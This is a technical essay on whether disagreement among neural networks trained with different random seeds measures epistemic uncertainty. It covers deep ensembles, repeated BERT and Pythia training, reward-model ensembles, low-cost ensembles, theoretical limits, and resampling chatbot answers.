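Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so even one model may give conflicting answers to the same question. Sampling the same model repeatedly measures how often this happens. If two answers from the same model conflict 30% of the time and two answers from different models conflict 50% of the time, only the extra 20 percentage points come from the difference between the models. Grouping answers also introduces errors, which Van der Wal and colleagues avoided by using multiple-choice questions.

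### What the seed changes

The approach that needs the least compute trains several output layers on one shared network, so they all receive the same embedding. If feature collapse has given an unfamiliar input the embedding of a familiar one, their disagreement will be the same for both. The sub-ensemble in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark had this design, and its disagreement detected images from other datasets no better than chance.

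Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, so the embeddings can also differ between runs, even though every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Varying the pretraining seed takes the most compute, and it is the only one of these choices that can show what depends on randomness in pretraining.

### Why models diverge where data are thin

A tiny triage model might, for example, add a weight a if a message mentions chest pain and a weight b if it mentions sweating, and recommend emergency care if the total exceeds 1. If the two symptoms always occur together in the training data, with a target score of 2, any weights with a + b = 2 fit the data.

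One seed starts the weights (a, b) at (0.6, 0.0) and another at (−0.2, 0.4). Because the symptoms always occur together in the training messages, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The first model ends at (1.3, 0.7) and the second at (0.7, 1.3), so both give every training message a score of 2. But for a patient with chest pain and no sweating, the first model's score is 1.3 and the second's is 0.7, so only the first recommends emergency care. The seed alone determines the difference between the two weights, because training never changes it.

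A few training messages about chest pain alone would fix the value of a, and the disagreement would disappear. Here, disagreement reveals a gap that more data would fill, but only because the two seeds led to different solutions. Two models that both started at (0.6, 0.0) would agree even though the training data doesn't determine the answer.

### Deep ensembles and the hundred BERTs

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) made this approach popular. The method trains about five networks on the full training set, with different random starting weights and data orders, and averages their probabilities. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the results worse. On ImageNet, five networks reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and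 ten reduced it to 18.7%.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" tested unfamiliar inputs by training networks on handwritten digits and showing them letters. The entropy of the average prediction on the letters rose as networks were added, which is the desired result. This is evidence about total uncertainty more than about disagreement. The paper examined disagreement only by looking at examples, and measured it by summing the KL divergence of each network's prediction from the average, which equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of networks. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so networks can agree on an unfamiliar input when it resembles their training data.

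In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. On MNLI, the standard test for this task, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

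They then used HANS, a test on which simple shortcuts fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that looks only for shared words will conclude that it does. On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The best and worst models must therefore have disagreed on at least 66% of these sentences, even though they scored almost the same on the ordinary test.

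*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that models that used grammar and models that matched words lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. The seed seems to have determined which region a model ended up in.

Disagreement between seeds can miss errors that the models share. McCoy's team also found that no model scored above 4% on passive sentences, such as "the student was stopped by the doctor" paired with "the student stopped the doctor", and the average was 1%. Since HANS has only two possible answers, any two models could disagree on at most 8% of these sentences, even though both got nearly all of them wrong.

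The models also split evenly on eight ordinary MNLI examples. One of these pairs a statement that "more than 100 judges, lawyers and dignitaries" attended a gathering with a statement that "152 judges and lawyers showed up". McCoy and colleagues suggest that such examples lie close to a boundary between labels that is roughly the same in every model. If so, an even split can simply mean that the example is borderline, as in the first row of the table of probabilities.

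### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data resembling the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data. The tiny triage model's training is underspecified because any weights that add up to 2 fit its data.

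They distinguish this from a problem in the data itself, citing a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so using them would improve any model's predictions on that data. Models retrained with new seeds would tend to repeat such a mistake, whereas underspecification leads them to make different mistakes. Seed divergence can therefore help find gaps in the data but is much less likely to reveal misleading data.

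D'Amour's team trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Two copies disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary test images and on 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings. Some of the increase comes from the choice of objects, because disagreement was already 24.5% on the ImageNet classes that also appear in ObjectNet. The copies' accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied (mean 25.9%, standard deviation 0.2 percentage points), so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

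In a test closer to real use, the team fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the seed. The models' accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar test of skin-condition classifiers gave weaker evidence. Accuracy seemed to vary systematically between models for one of the four skin types, but chance could explain the variation for the other three.

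For language, the team pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to separate the effects of the two stages. They compared the variation between pretraining runs with the variation among fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, using a ratio that should be near 1 if the pretraining seed makes no difference. The ratio was 1.7 on MNLI questions from the same genres as the training data and 20.2 on questions from other genres. On tests with unusual sentences, including HANS, it ranged from 4.8 to 25.1. Fine-tuning thus didn't erase the effects of the pretraining seed, though these barely showed on the most familiar data.

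### Repeated pretraining of language models

*PolyPythias* tracked such differences throughout pretraining. Agreement peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had only begun to answer better than chance. It fell to a moderate 0.5 by about step 10,000 and was still about 0.5 at the end of training.

So the models agreed most when they had learned very little. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that language models first rely on how common each word is and only later on context. Such a crude rule would give similar answers whatever the seed. Agreement between seeds therefore may not indicate knowledge, at least in models that are barely trained on a subject.

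The models' internal representations varied less across seeds than their answers did. Small classifiers trained on the embeddings recovered grammatical and other linguistic information about equally well for each seed, and this information developed along similar paths. Two runs can therefore encode similar linguistic information and still pick different answers to a science question.

In two of the ten runs of the largest model, which had 410 million weights, the training loss spiked and the final accuracy was unusually far from the average for that size. A run like this could raise an ensemble's disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so it makes sense to check each member's ordinary performance before interpreting the disagreement. The study stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost, and its models did no better than chance on several of the harder tests, so it can't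 show how much today's far larger models would differ between pretraining seeds.

### Reward models that choose between texts

A reward model scores a language model's outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used reward models to compare pretraining seeds directly with fine-tuning seeds. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to three billion weights, and fine-tuned every copy five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Each pretraining run also saw a different sample of the same text collection, so changing the pretraining seed changed the data somewhat.

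The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The team then gave pairs of reward models the same candidate summaries and checked how often both picked the same one as best.

| Number of candidates | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Expected by chance |
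|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

This measures disagreement about free text without judging whether two answers mean the same thing. A larger set is more likely to contain several summaries of almost equal quality, so the method doesn't measure only missing knowledge. But the comparison between the two middle columns is fair, and it shows that models with different pretraining disagree more.

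Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that reward models with shared pretraining overrate the same outputs, so some of their higher agreement is shared error rather than a sign of reliability. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave that choice 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it only 2.35.

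Ensembles of five reward models also selected better summaries than a single reward model did. A larger reward model rated the selected summary higher than an ordinary one in 90.0% of cases when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when only their fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the selection.

These gains came mostly from averaging. The team also tried penalizing disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average. With different pretraining seeds, this raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1% for the smallest models but lowered it from 90.0% to 89.5% for the largest. Even ensemble members with different pretraining seeds shared some errors, such as overrating answers formatted as lists, and a penalty for disagreement can't detect an error that every member makes.

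### When disagreement predicts the error rate

Researchers can sometimes estimate how often a model is wrong, without labelled test data, by measuring how often two training seeds disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds. If each network is wrong on 10% of the test images, the two could disagree on between 0% of them (if they make identical errors) and 20% (if their errors never overlap). The measured disagreement was close to the error rate. When only the starting weights or the data order differed, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

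Their explanation is calibration. Let q_k be the share of all possible training runs that choose class k for a given input. Two random runs disagree with probability

$$\sum_k q_k(1-q_k) .$$

If the ensemble is calibrated, a class that 60% of the runs choose is correct 60% of the time. The true label then behaves like the vote of one more run, so the average error rate of a run equals the rate at which two runs disagree. With two classes and a 60 to 40 split, both rates are 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%.

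The equality is much less exact in the experiments by D'Amour's and McCoy's teams. D'Amour's team fine-tuned the image model BiT 30 times from one pretrained network.

| Models | Test data | Pairs disagree | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 16.0% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 50.9% | 74.1% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 25.3% | 48.0% |
| BERT | MNLI | 6.9% | 16% |

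Disagreement rises with error but always underestimates it. The error is about 1.5 times the disagreement for ResNet-50, which started from random weights, and about twice the disagreement for the models with shared pretraining. A shared starting point probably leads to more shared errors, but it doesn't always make the estimate inaccurate. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on another, disagreement roughly equaled error in nine of the twelve combinations.

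Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a user would most want an estimate of the error. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone with enough labels can measure the error directly.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes a way to predict a fine-tuned model's accuracy on shifted data by comparing the predictions of many pairs of such models. For some shifts, plotting each pair's agreement on shifted data against its agreement on familiar data gives a straight line, and the models' accuracies fall along nearly the same line. In a simplified example, suppose one pair agrees on 90% of familiar examples and 70% of shifted ones, and another agrees on 80% and 50%. The line through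 these points predicts that a model with 85% accuracy on familiar data will have 60% accuracy on shifted data. The method needs labels only for the familiar data, and it doesn't require disagreement to equal error.

The study built its ensembles from several base models and random starting weights for the output layer. On CIFAR10.1, a newer set of test images for CIFAR-10, one version of the method predicted accuracy with an average error of 1.95%, compared with 16.95% for a baseline that used raw agreement. On corrupted ImageNet images, the average errors were 15.03% and 32.27%, excluding shifts where agreement was only weakly correlated. Users can check this correlation without labels, but the method gives no estimate for shifts where it is too weak.

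### Why this doesn't validate single warnings

We can infer little about any one input from a good estimate for a whole dataset. Suppose a very large ensemble classifies 90 messages into two classes. Three quarters of the models choose the right class on each of 80 messages, and every model chooses the wrong class on the other 10.

| Messages | Chance that two models disagree | Chance that a model is wrong |
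|---|---|---|
| 80 with a split vote | 37.5% | 25% |
| 10 with a unanimous wrong vote | 0% | 100% |
| All 90, on average | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The average disagreement equals the average error. But if the clinic uses the majority vote, all 80 split votes are right and all 10 unanimous votes are wrong. Disagreement is therefore lower for every wrong answer than for any right one, so its AUROC for finding wrong answers is 0. Real ensembles won't be this extreme, but the example shows that a match between disagreement and error over a dataset doesn't establish that disagreement can warn of errors on individual inputs. Testing that requires labels for individual inputs and a measure such as AUROC.

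### Cheaper ensembles

Eight separately fine-tuned models need eight times the storage of one. Two methods reduce this by freezing the pretrained weights and giving each model a small set of its own weights.

A LoRA ensemble uses low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune large models by training relatively few parameters. Each member adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, which contains 589,824 numbers, thin matrices of rank 8 contain only 12,288 numbers per member.

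Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, use even fewer. Any weight matrix can be written as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} ,$$

where the vector v_i picks out a direction in the layer's input, u_i gives the corresponding direction in its output, and the singular value σ_i determines how strongly the layer passes it on. The method freezes the directions and gives each member its own singular values. If the original values are 3 and 1, one member might start at 3.03 and 0.99 and another at 2.98 and 1.01. Training then moves them further apart. The same 768 by 768 matrix needs 768 singular values per member, plus 768 numbers for a constant shift of the output.

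Compared with a single BERT model, an ensemble of eight separate models adds 700% to the number of weights, the LoRA ensemble of eight adds 10.3%, and the singular value ensemble of eight adds 1.0%. None of them saves much computation in use, because every member still has to process every input. Eight members need about 175 billion operations for a short text, compared with 22 billion for one.

Turkoglu's team used the language model LLaMA-2-7B to compare the methods on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Several figures for the other methods come from earlier papers.

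| Method | Members | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 84.7% | 13.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 85.8% | 9.9% |
| Output layers only | 5 | 72.0% | 6.0% |
| LoRA ensemble | 5 | 86.0% | 9.0% |
| Singular value ensemble | 4 | 84.9% | 5.8% |
| Singular value ensemble | 16 | 85.8% | 3.8% |

The singular value ensemble was better calibrated, even with only four members, but the LoRA ensemble was better at detecting unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the confidence of the average prediction had an AUROC of 0.828 for the LoRA ensemble, 0.816 for the singular value ensemble, 0.792 for a deep ensemble and 0.766 for a single model.

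Confidence isn't disagreement, so the team also tested mutual information, in a single run.

| Ensemble | Mutual information, familiar images | Mutual information, unfamiliar images | AUROC of mutual information | AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.110 | 0.354 | 0.825 | 0.819 |
| Singular value ensemble | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.827 | 0.839 |

The members of the lower-compute ensemble disagree far less, but their disagreement separates the two datasets just as well because it also rises more than threefold on the unfamiliar images. However, the entropy of that ensemble's average prediction separated the datasets slightly better than the disagreement did. Most of the benefit may therefore come from averaging several models, as it did with the reward models.

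The method depends heavily on good pretraining. On CIFAR-100, it ranked best among the ensembles when it started from the strongest pretrained network and worst when it started from a randomly initialized one. Turkoglu and colleagues also note that members can inherit biases from the pretrained network, because they all reuse its directions. Eisenstein's results suggest that such an ensemble will miss some of the disagreement that different pretraining runs would reveal.

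The amount of disagreement also depends on a setting the developer chooses. In a test on flower photographs, Turkoglu's team varied the size of the random changes to the starting singular values. With no change, all members were identical and the mutual information was 0. With changes of about 1%, it was 0.039 and accuracy was 94.8%. With changes of about 10%, it rose to 0.106 while accuracy fell to 76.3%. The training data were the same each time, so mutual information can't be an absolute measure of missing knowledge. A developer can use it to rank inputs within one ensemble, but a threshold chosen for one ensemble may be useless for another.

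## Why models trained with different seeds can agree and still be wrong

Because a developer can change how much an ensemble disagrees without changing its training data, models can agree more without having learned more. This is a problem for the usual argument that agreement shows knowledge, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Models trained with different seeds are a fair sample of the hypotheses that fit the training data.
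2. If the data left an answer open, some of those hypotheses would give a different answer, and a large enough sample would include one.
3. The models all give the same answer.
4. So the data settle the answer.
5. An answer that the data settle is correct.

Step 5 fails whenever the data are misleading, as with the mislabelled messages about jaw pain. Step 2 needs enough models, because if a fifth of the hypotheses disagree with the rest, five randomly chosen models will still all agree 33% of the time, and ten models 11% of the time.

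Step 1 is the hardest to defend. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls it an assumption that may be difficult to meet, though results so far are promising, and notes that variety seems harder to obtain in larger models. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, explains that when the assumption fails and members reach very similar solutions, their estimated uncertainty is low even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

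### Do seeds sample what the data allow?

The best evidence for step 1 comes from *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, in which Jain and Bates compare variation due to the seed with variation due to which examples happened to be in the training set. They imitate the second kind by giving the existing examples random weights and retraining, a technique called the bootstrap. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the mutual information from bootstrapped models approaches the ideal Bayesian value as the data grow. They also split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to seeds and a part due to data. To do this for CIFAR-10, they trained 110 networks, ten on the full data and ten on each of ten reweighted versions.

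| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics, fine-tuned TinyBERT | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Seeds contributed more than the choice of data in all four tasks, and an ordinary ensemble captured most of their contribution. So the ensemble captures most of what the bootstrap measures.

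But the bootstrap only reweights existing examples. If all the training data in Young's hidden-bit example come from X = 0, so does every bootstrapped dataset, and bootstrapping can't reveal the gap at X = 1. The proof also assumes that the data would eventually determine the model's parameters, which is false in that example. Jain and Bates themselves call this assumption tenuous for deep networks. They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting more data would. If so, much of the uncertainty the ensemble measures comes from randomness in training rather than a lack of data.

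Models trained with different seeds can also end far apart in weight space and still represent the same hypothesis. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the predictions. In one experiment in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026), reorderings of this kind accounted for all the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

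### When every model learns to hedge

Young proves two theorems about what disagreement measures. Theorem 5 covers training in which one prediction is better than all others. In its example, which uses the hidden bit J with 10% label noise, a network trains on an endless series of small tasks, each with a new J. In each task, the network sees twelve coin flips from X = 0 and predicts the label at X = 1. The flips contain no information about J, so the label is 1 half the time regardless of how they land.

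A network that always predicts 50% has a logarithmic loss of 1 bit. A network that gives one label 90% has a loss of 0.152 bits when that label is correct and 3.322 bits when it isn't, for an average of 1.737 bits. Training therefore pushes every network toward 50%, whatever its seed. The disagreement between seeds disappears even though the uncertainty about J remains, with the mutual information still at 0.531 bits.

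The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The networks can represent the best prediction, and no other prediction has an equally low loss.
- With enough training, networks from every seed get arbitrarily close to it.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all members agree.

Expected disagreement then shrinks to zero for an ensemble of any size, so adding members doesn't help. If an ensemble sampled the possible values of J, half its members would predict 90% and half would predict 10%, and their disagreement would be the correct 0.531 bits. But each of those members would have a higher loss, 1.737 bits, so training removes the differences needed to measure epistemic uncertainty.

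Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the test ten times. The true mutual information was 0.3681 nats (0.531 bits) throughout. The estimate was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000. The early estimate was closer only because the networks still differed in their random starting weights.

These networks agree on a prediction of 50%, which is the best one available, and its entropy of 1 bit is the correct total uncertainty. A clinic that withholds uncertain answers would withhold this one. But the ensemble wrongly attributes the whole bit to chance, so a user would conclude that no data could help, although a few labels from X = 1 would.

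### When disagreement is left over from the starting weights

Theorem 6 covers the opposite case, in which many solutions fit the training data perfectly. Take a linear model with two weights, which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example with input (1, 0) and label 3. The error on this example depends only on w₁, so training moves w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged.

At the input (0, 1), the model predicts w₂, which still has its random starting value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, the variance of the predictions across seeds is α², or 0.01 when α = 0.1. A Bayesian whose prior gives the true weights a standard deviation of 1 would calculate a variance of 1, because the data don't constrain w₂.

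| Query | Variance across seeds, α = 0.1 | Variance across seeds, α = 10 | Bayesian variance, prior scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0.04 | 400 | 4 |

For any number of weights, the variance across seeds is

$$\alpha^2 \,\lVert P_N x \rVert^2 ,$$

where P_N x is the part of the query x at right angles to every training input. For a prior of scale τ, the Bayesian variance is the same expression with τ in place of α, so the ensemble is off by a factor of (α/τ)². Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights and 20 training examples. It matched with a median error of 1.9%, and the ensemble gave the right variance only when the starting scale happened to equal the prior scale.

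Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty is true of the size of the disagreement, but the ranking of the queries is the same in every column of the table. When the prior treats all directions alike, the two variances are proportional, so an ensemble with a badly chosen α would have the same AUROC as the exact Bayesian answer. Theorem 6 is therefore more an argument against reading disagreement as an absolute amount, or setting a fixed threshold for it, than against using it to rank inputs.

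The problem is worse for fine-tuned models than the table suggests, because every copy starts from the same pretrained weights. For those weights, α is 0 and the formula gives no disagreement. Real copies still disagree somewhat because they also differ in their new output layers and in data order. But the formula gives a simple reason why Eisenstein's reward models agreed more often, and overrated the same outputs, when they shared their pretraining.

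### Can better starting weights repair the ensemble?

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already described a version of this problem in agents that learn from rewards. An agent that has never received a reward has only zeros to learn from. The members of an ordinary ensemble may then all predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited, and their agreement gives the agent no reason to explore those places.

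Their remedy makes each member start from a different belief and keeps pulling it back toward that belief. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, each member goes through three steps:

1. Draw a set of weights w̃ from the prior.
2. Add random noise to the training labels, with the same variance σ² as the real noise.
3. Find the weights w that minimize the squared error on the noisy labels plus a penalty for moving away from w̃:

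$$\sum_i (\tilde y_i - w^{\top}x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\lVert \tilde w - w \rVert^2 ,$$

where λ is the variance of the prior. Osband and colleagues prove that each member is then an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. In the two-weight example with σ² = λ = 1, the second weight stays at its drawn value, so its variance across members is 1, as it should be. The first weight ends halfway between the noisy label and the drawn value. Its variance is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5, which is also the Bayesian answer.

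For neural networks, they add a second network with fixed random weights to each ensemble member and train only the first, so that their sum fits the data. Where there is training data, the trainable network can compensate for the fixed one, and the members agree. Elsewhere the fixed networks differ, so the predictions differ too. The samples are no longer exactly Bayesian, but this version clearly outperformed ensembles without such a mechanism in their experiments.

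So an ensemble can be designed to make step 1 of the argument true, at least in simple models. Young accepts this and presents Theorem 6 as the result for ensembles that aren't designed this way, as is usual. The remedy is also hard to apply to a foundation model, because it requires a believable prior over functions, and nobody knows the right scale for one over chatbot answers. It probably wouldn't prevent the collapse in Theorem 5 either, since a flexible network could learn to cancel its fixed random part and predict 50% again.

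Neither theorem describes ordinary fine-tuning. Theorem 5 requires an unlimited supply of new tasks and training that reaches the best possible prediction, whereas Zhou and Li trained for ten passes over 700 messages. Theorem 6 requires a linear model and noiseless labels. Fine-tuning also changes a network's internal features, and developers often stop it early. Young says only that practical ensembles lie somewhere between the two cases.

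Pretraining seems closer to the setting of Theorem 5, because a language model makes predictions about many kinds of documents, and many of them omit the facts needed to determine the next word. Yet the ten seeds in *PolyPythias* agreed only moderately at the end of pretraining. Those models were small and evidently far from the limit in which all seeds give the same answer.

### Does disagreement vanish as models grow?

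Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes a reason why larger models might disagree less. He begins with a case that is easy to prove. Suppose half of all seeds produce a model that predicts 90% for a class and the other half produce one that predicts 10%. The predictions of single models then have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If we average 64 models at a time and treat each average as one big model, the big models' predictions lie near 50%, with a standard deviation of only 5 points, so an ensemble of big models shows little disagreement. The models inside each big model still disagree, but comparing the big models' final outputs doesn't reveal this.

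Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in different ways, from 24 single models to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell, and detection of unfamiliar images (photographs of house numbers) slowly got worse.

He hypothesizes that a single wide network works somewhat like such a group, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits at several widths and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data.

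| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement shrinks as the networks get wider, but detection gets slightly better. Mutual information fell to about a quarter of its original value on digits but only to about half on clothing, so digits and clothing became easier to tell apart. As with Theorem 6, the size of the signal changed much more than how it ranked inputs. This may not hold elsewhere. Kirsch cites Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection deteriorated significantly when similar networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

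If a wide network contains hidden disagreement, it might be possible to extract it. Kirsch searched one of the digit networks, at 64 times the base width, for ten subsets of its weights that differed as much as possible while each still classified digits well. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. This is suggestive, but some of the disagreement may come from the search, which rewarded subsets for being different. The entropy of the sub-networks' average prediction was also a poorer detector than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

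Kirsch used another method for large pretrained models. Many image classifiers compute features at each position in a grid over the image and average them before choosing a class. Kirsch removed the averaging from four pretrained classifiers, so that each position, or block of positions, gave its own prediction. He then treated these predictions as an ensemble of up to 49 members, or 256 for the MaxViT model, and checked whether their disagreement predicted errors on a newer ImageNet test set. By one measure of how closely accuracy followed uncertainty, the largest ensemble did better than the original model's entropy for ResNet-152 (0.054 against 0.046) but slightly worse for ResNeXt-101 (0.043 against 0.046) and MaxViT (0.037 against 0.043). Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising".

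These experiments don't measure how much large pretrained models differ between seeds, because each ensemble came from a single model. Predictions from different positions in an image can also disagree because the positions show different things, such as a dog and a lawn. Kirsch says that the experiments don't prove the mechanism. Collapse with width is well supported for small networks but is still a hypothesis for foundation models.

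In some network designs, disagreement between seeds collapses even when the networks aren't especially large. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that make predictions about graphs by combining information from neighbouring points. In classification, the epistemic term rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. When the test data shifted and errors grew, the members kept agreeing, and ensembling improved the logarithmic loss by less than 3%. On one of the datasets, a different kind of model had much higher epistemic uncertainty and a better loss, so the low disagreement didn't simply mean that the networks had learned enough.

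### More familiar data can make detection worse

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would be the wrong tool for finding unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, uncertainty about a model's parameters would disappear, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist and the measure could not detect them.

To show this, they took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. They approximated the Bayesian posterior for that layer with a Gaussian centred on the best weights, rather than training several seeds. As they added training examples, the Gaussian narrowed and detection of unfamiliar images got worse, until it was close to that of a single model with no posterior.

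The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose the familiar inputs aren't all exactly (1, 0) but vary a little in the second coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With label noise and prior both of variance 1, the Bayesian variance of w₂ after n examples is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.01\,n} .$$

The model's uncertainty at the query (0, 1) is 0.5 after 100 examples and has nearly disappeared, at 0.01, after 10,000. A distance-based detector would still flag the query, because it remains ten standard deviations from the familiar data in that coordinate.

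That isn't necessarily a fault. If the linear model is correct, 10,000 examples are enough to learn w₂, and the prediction at (0, 1) deserves confidence even though the input is unfamiliar. But the model may be wrong far from the data, as when a classifier with only three classes receives a picture of a fish. The posterior then narrows around a wrong answer that no amount of familiar data could correct. Li's result is good evidence that epistemic uncertainty differs from unfamiliarity, but weaker evidence that disagreement detects missing knowledge. It also doesn't apply to Young's hidden bit, where more data from X = 0 leave the uncertainty at X = 1 unchanged.

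### Asking one model ten times

Few chatbot users can retrain the model with a new seed, so they often resample its answers instead. Resampling measures how much one model's answers vary, rather than how much models trained with different seeds disagree. If one triage model gives "self-care" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, repeated answers from either one will look consistent, and only comparing the two models reveals the conflict. If both give it 50%, each model's answers will vary even though the models agree.

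*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines highly confident wrong answers, defined as those with an average token probability of at least 95%. Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, made these errors far more common. On 22,267 factual questions, the pretrained Mistral-7B made 97 of them and its instruction-tuned version made 1,366. The team then sampled ten new answers to each of 1,000 questions that had produced such errors.

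| Model | Temperature | Errors that persisted | Correct answer appeared | AUROC of self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 0.535 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 0.548 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 72.3% | 5.9% | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 49.5% | 10.8% | 0.525 |

Self-consistency, or how much the ten answers agree, separated confident errors from confident correct answers barely better than chance. Raising the temperature made the errors less persistent but hardly improved detection, presumably because it also made the correct answers vary. The entropy of the model's final layer did better, with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. It also needs no extra samples.

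The way the team selected the answers explains much of this result. A four-token answer with an average token probability of 95% has a total probability of about 81%, so most new samples will repeat it, right or wrong. Testing only such answers removes most of the variation that self-consistency relies on. The test is fair for someone who has already discarded every low-confidence answer and wants to catch the remaining errors, but it doesn't show that resampling is useless in general.

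Other studies found agreement between samples more useful. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement with three extra samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for a DeepSeek model and 0.790 for Anthropic's Sonnet on trivia questions. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, and all three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's and two of Sonnet's. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an Apple model that runs on the user's device. No low-compute signal from a single answer reliably flagged the model's confident failures on both trivia and math. Consistency across five samples did, but measuring it requires generating the extra answers.

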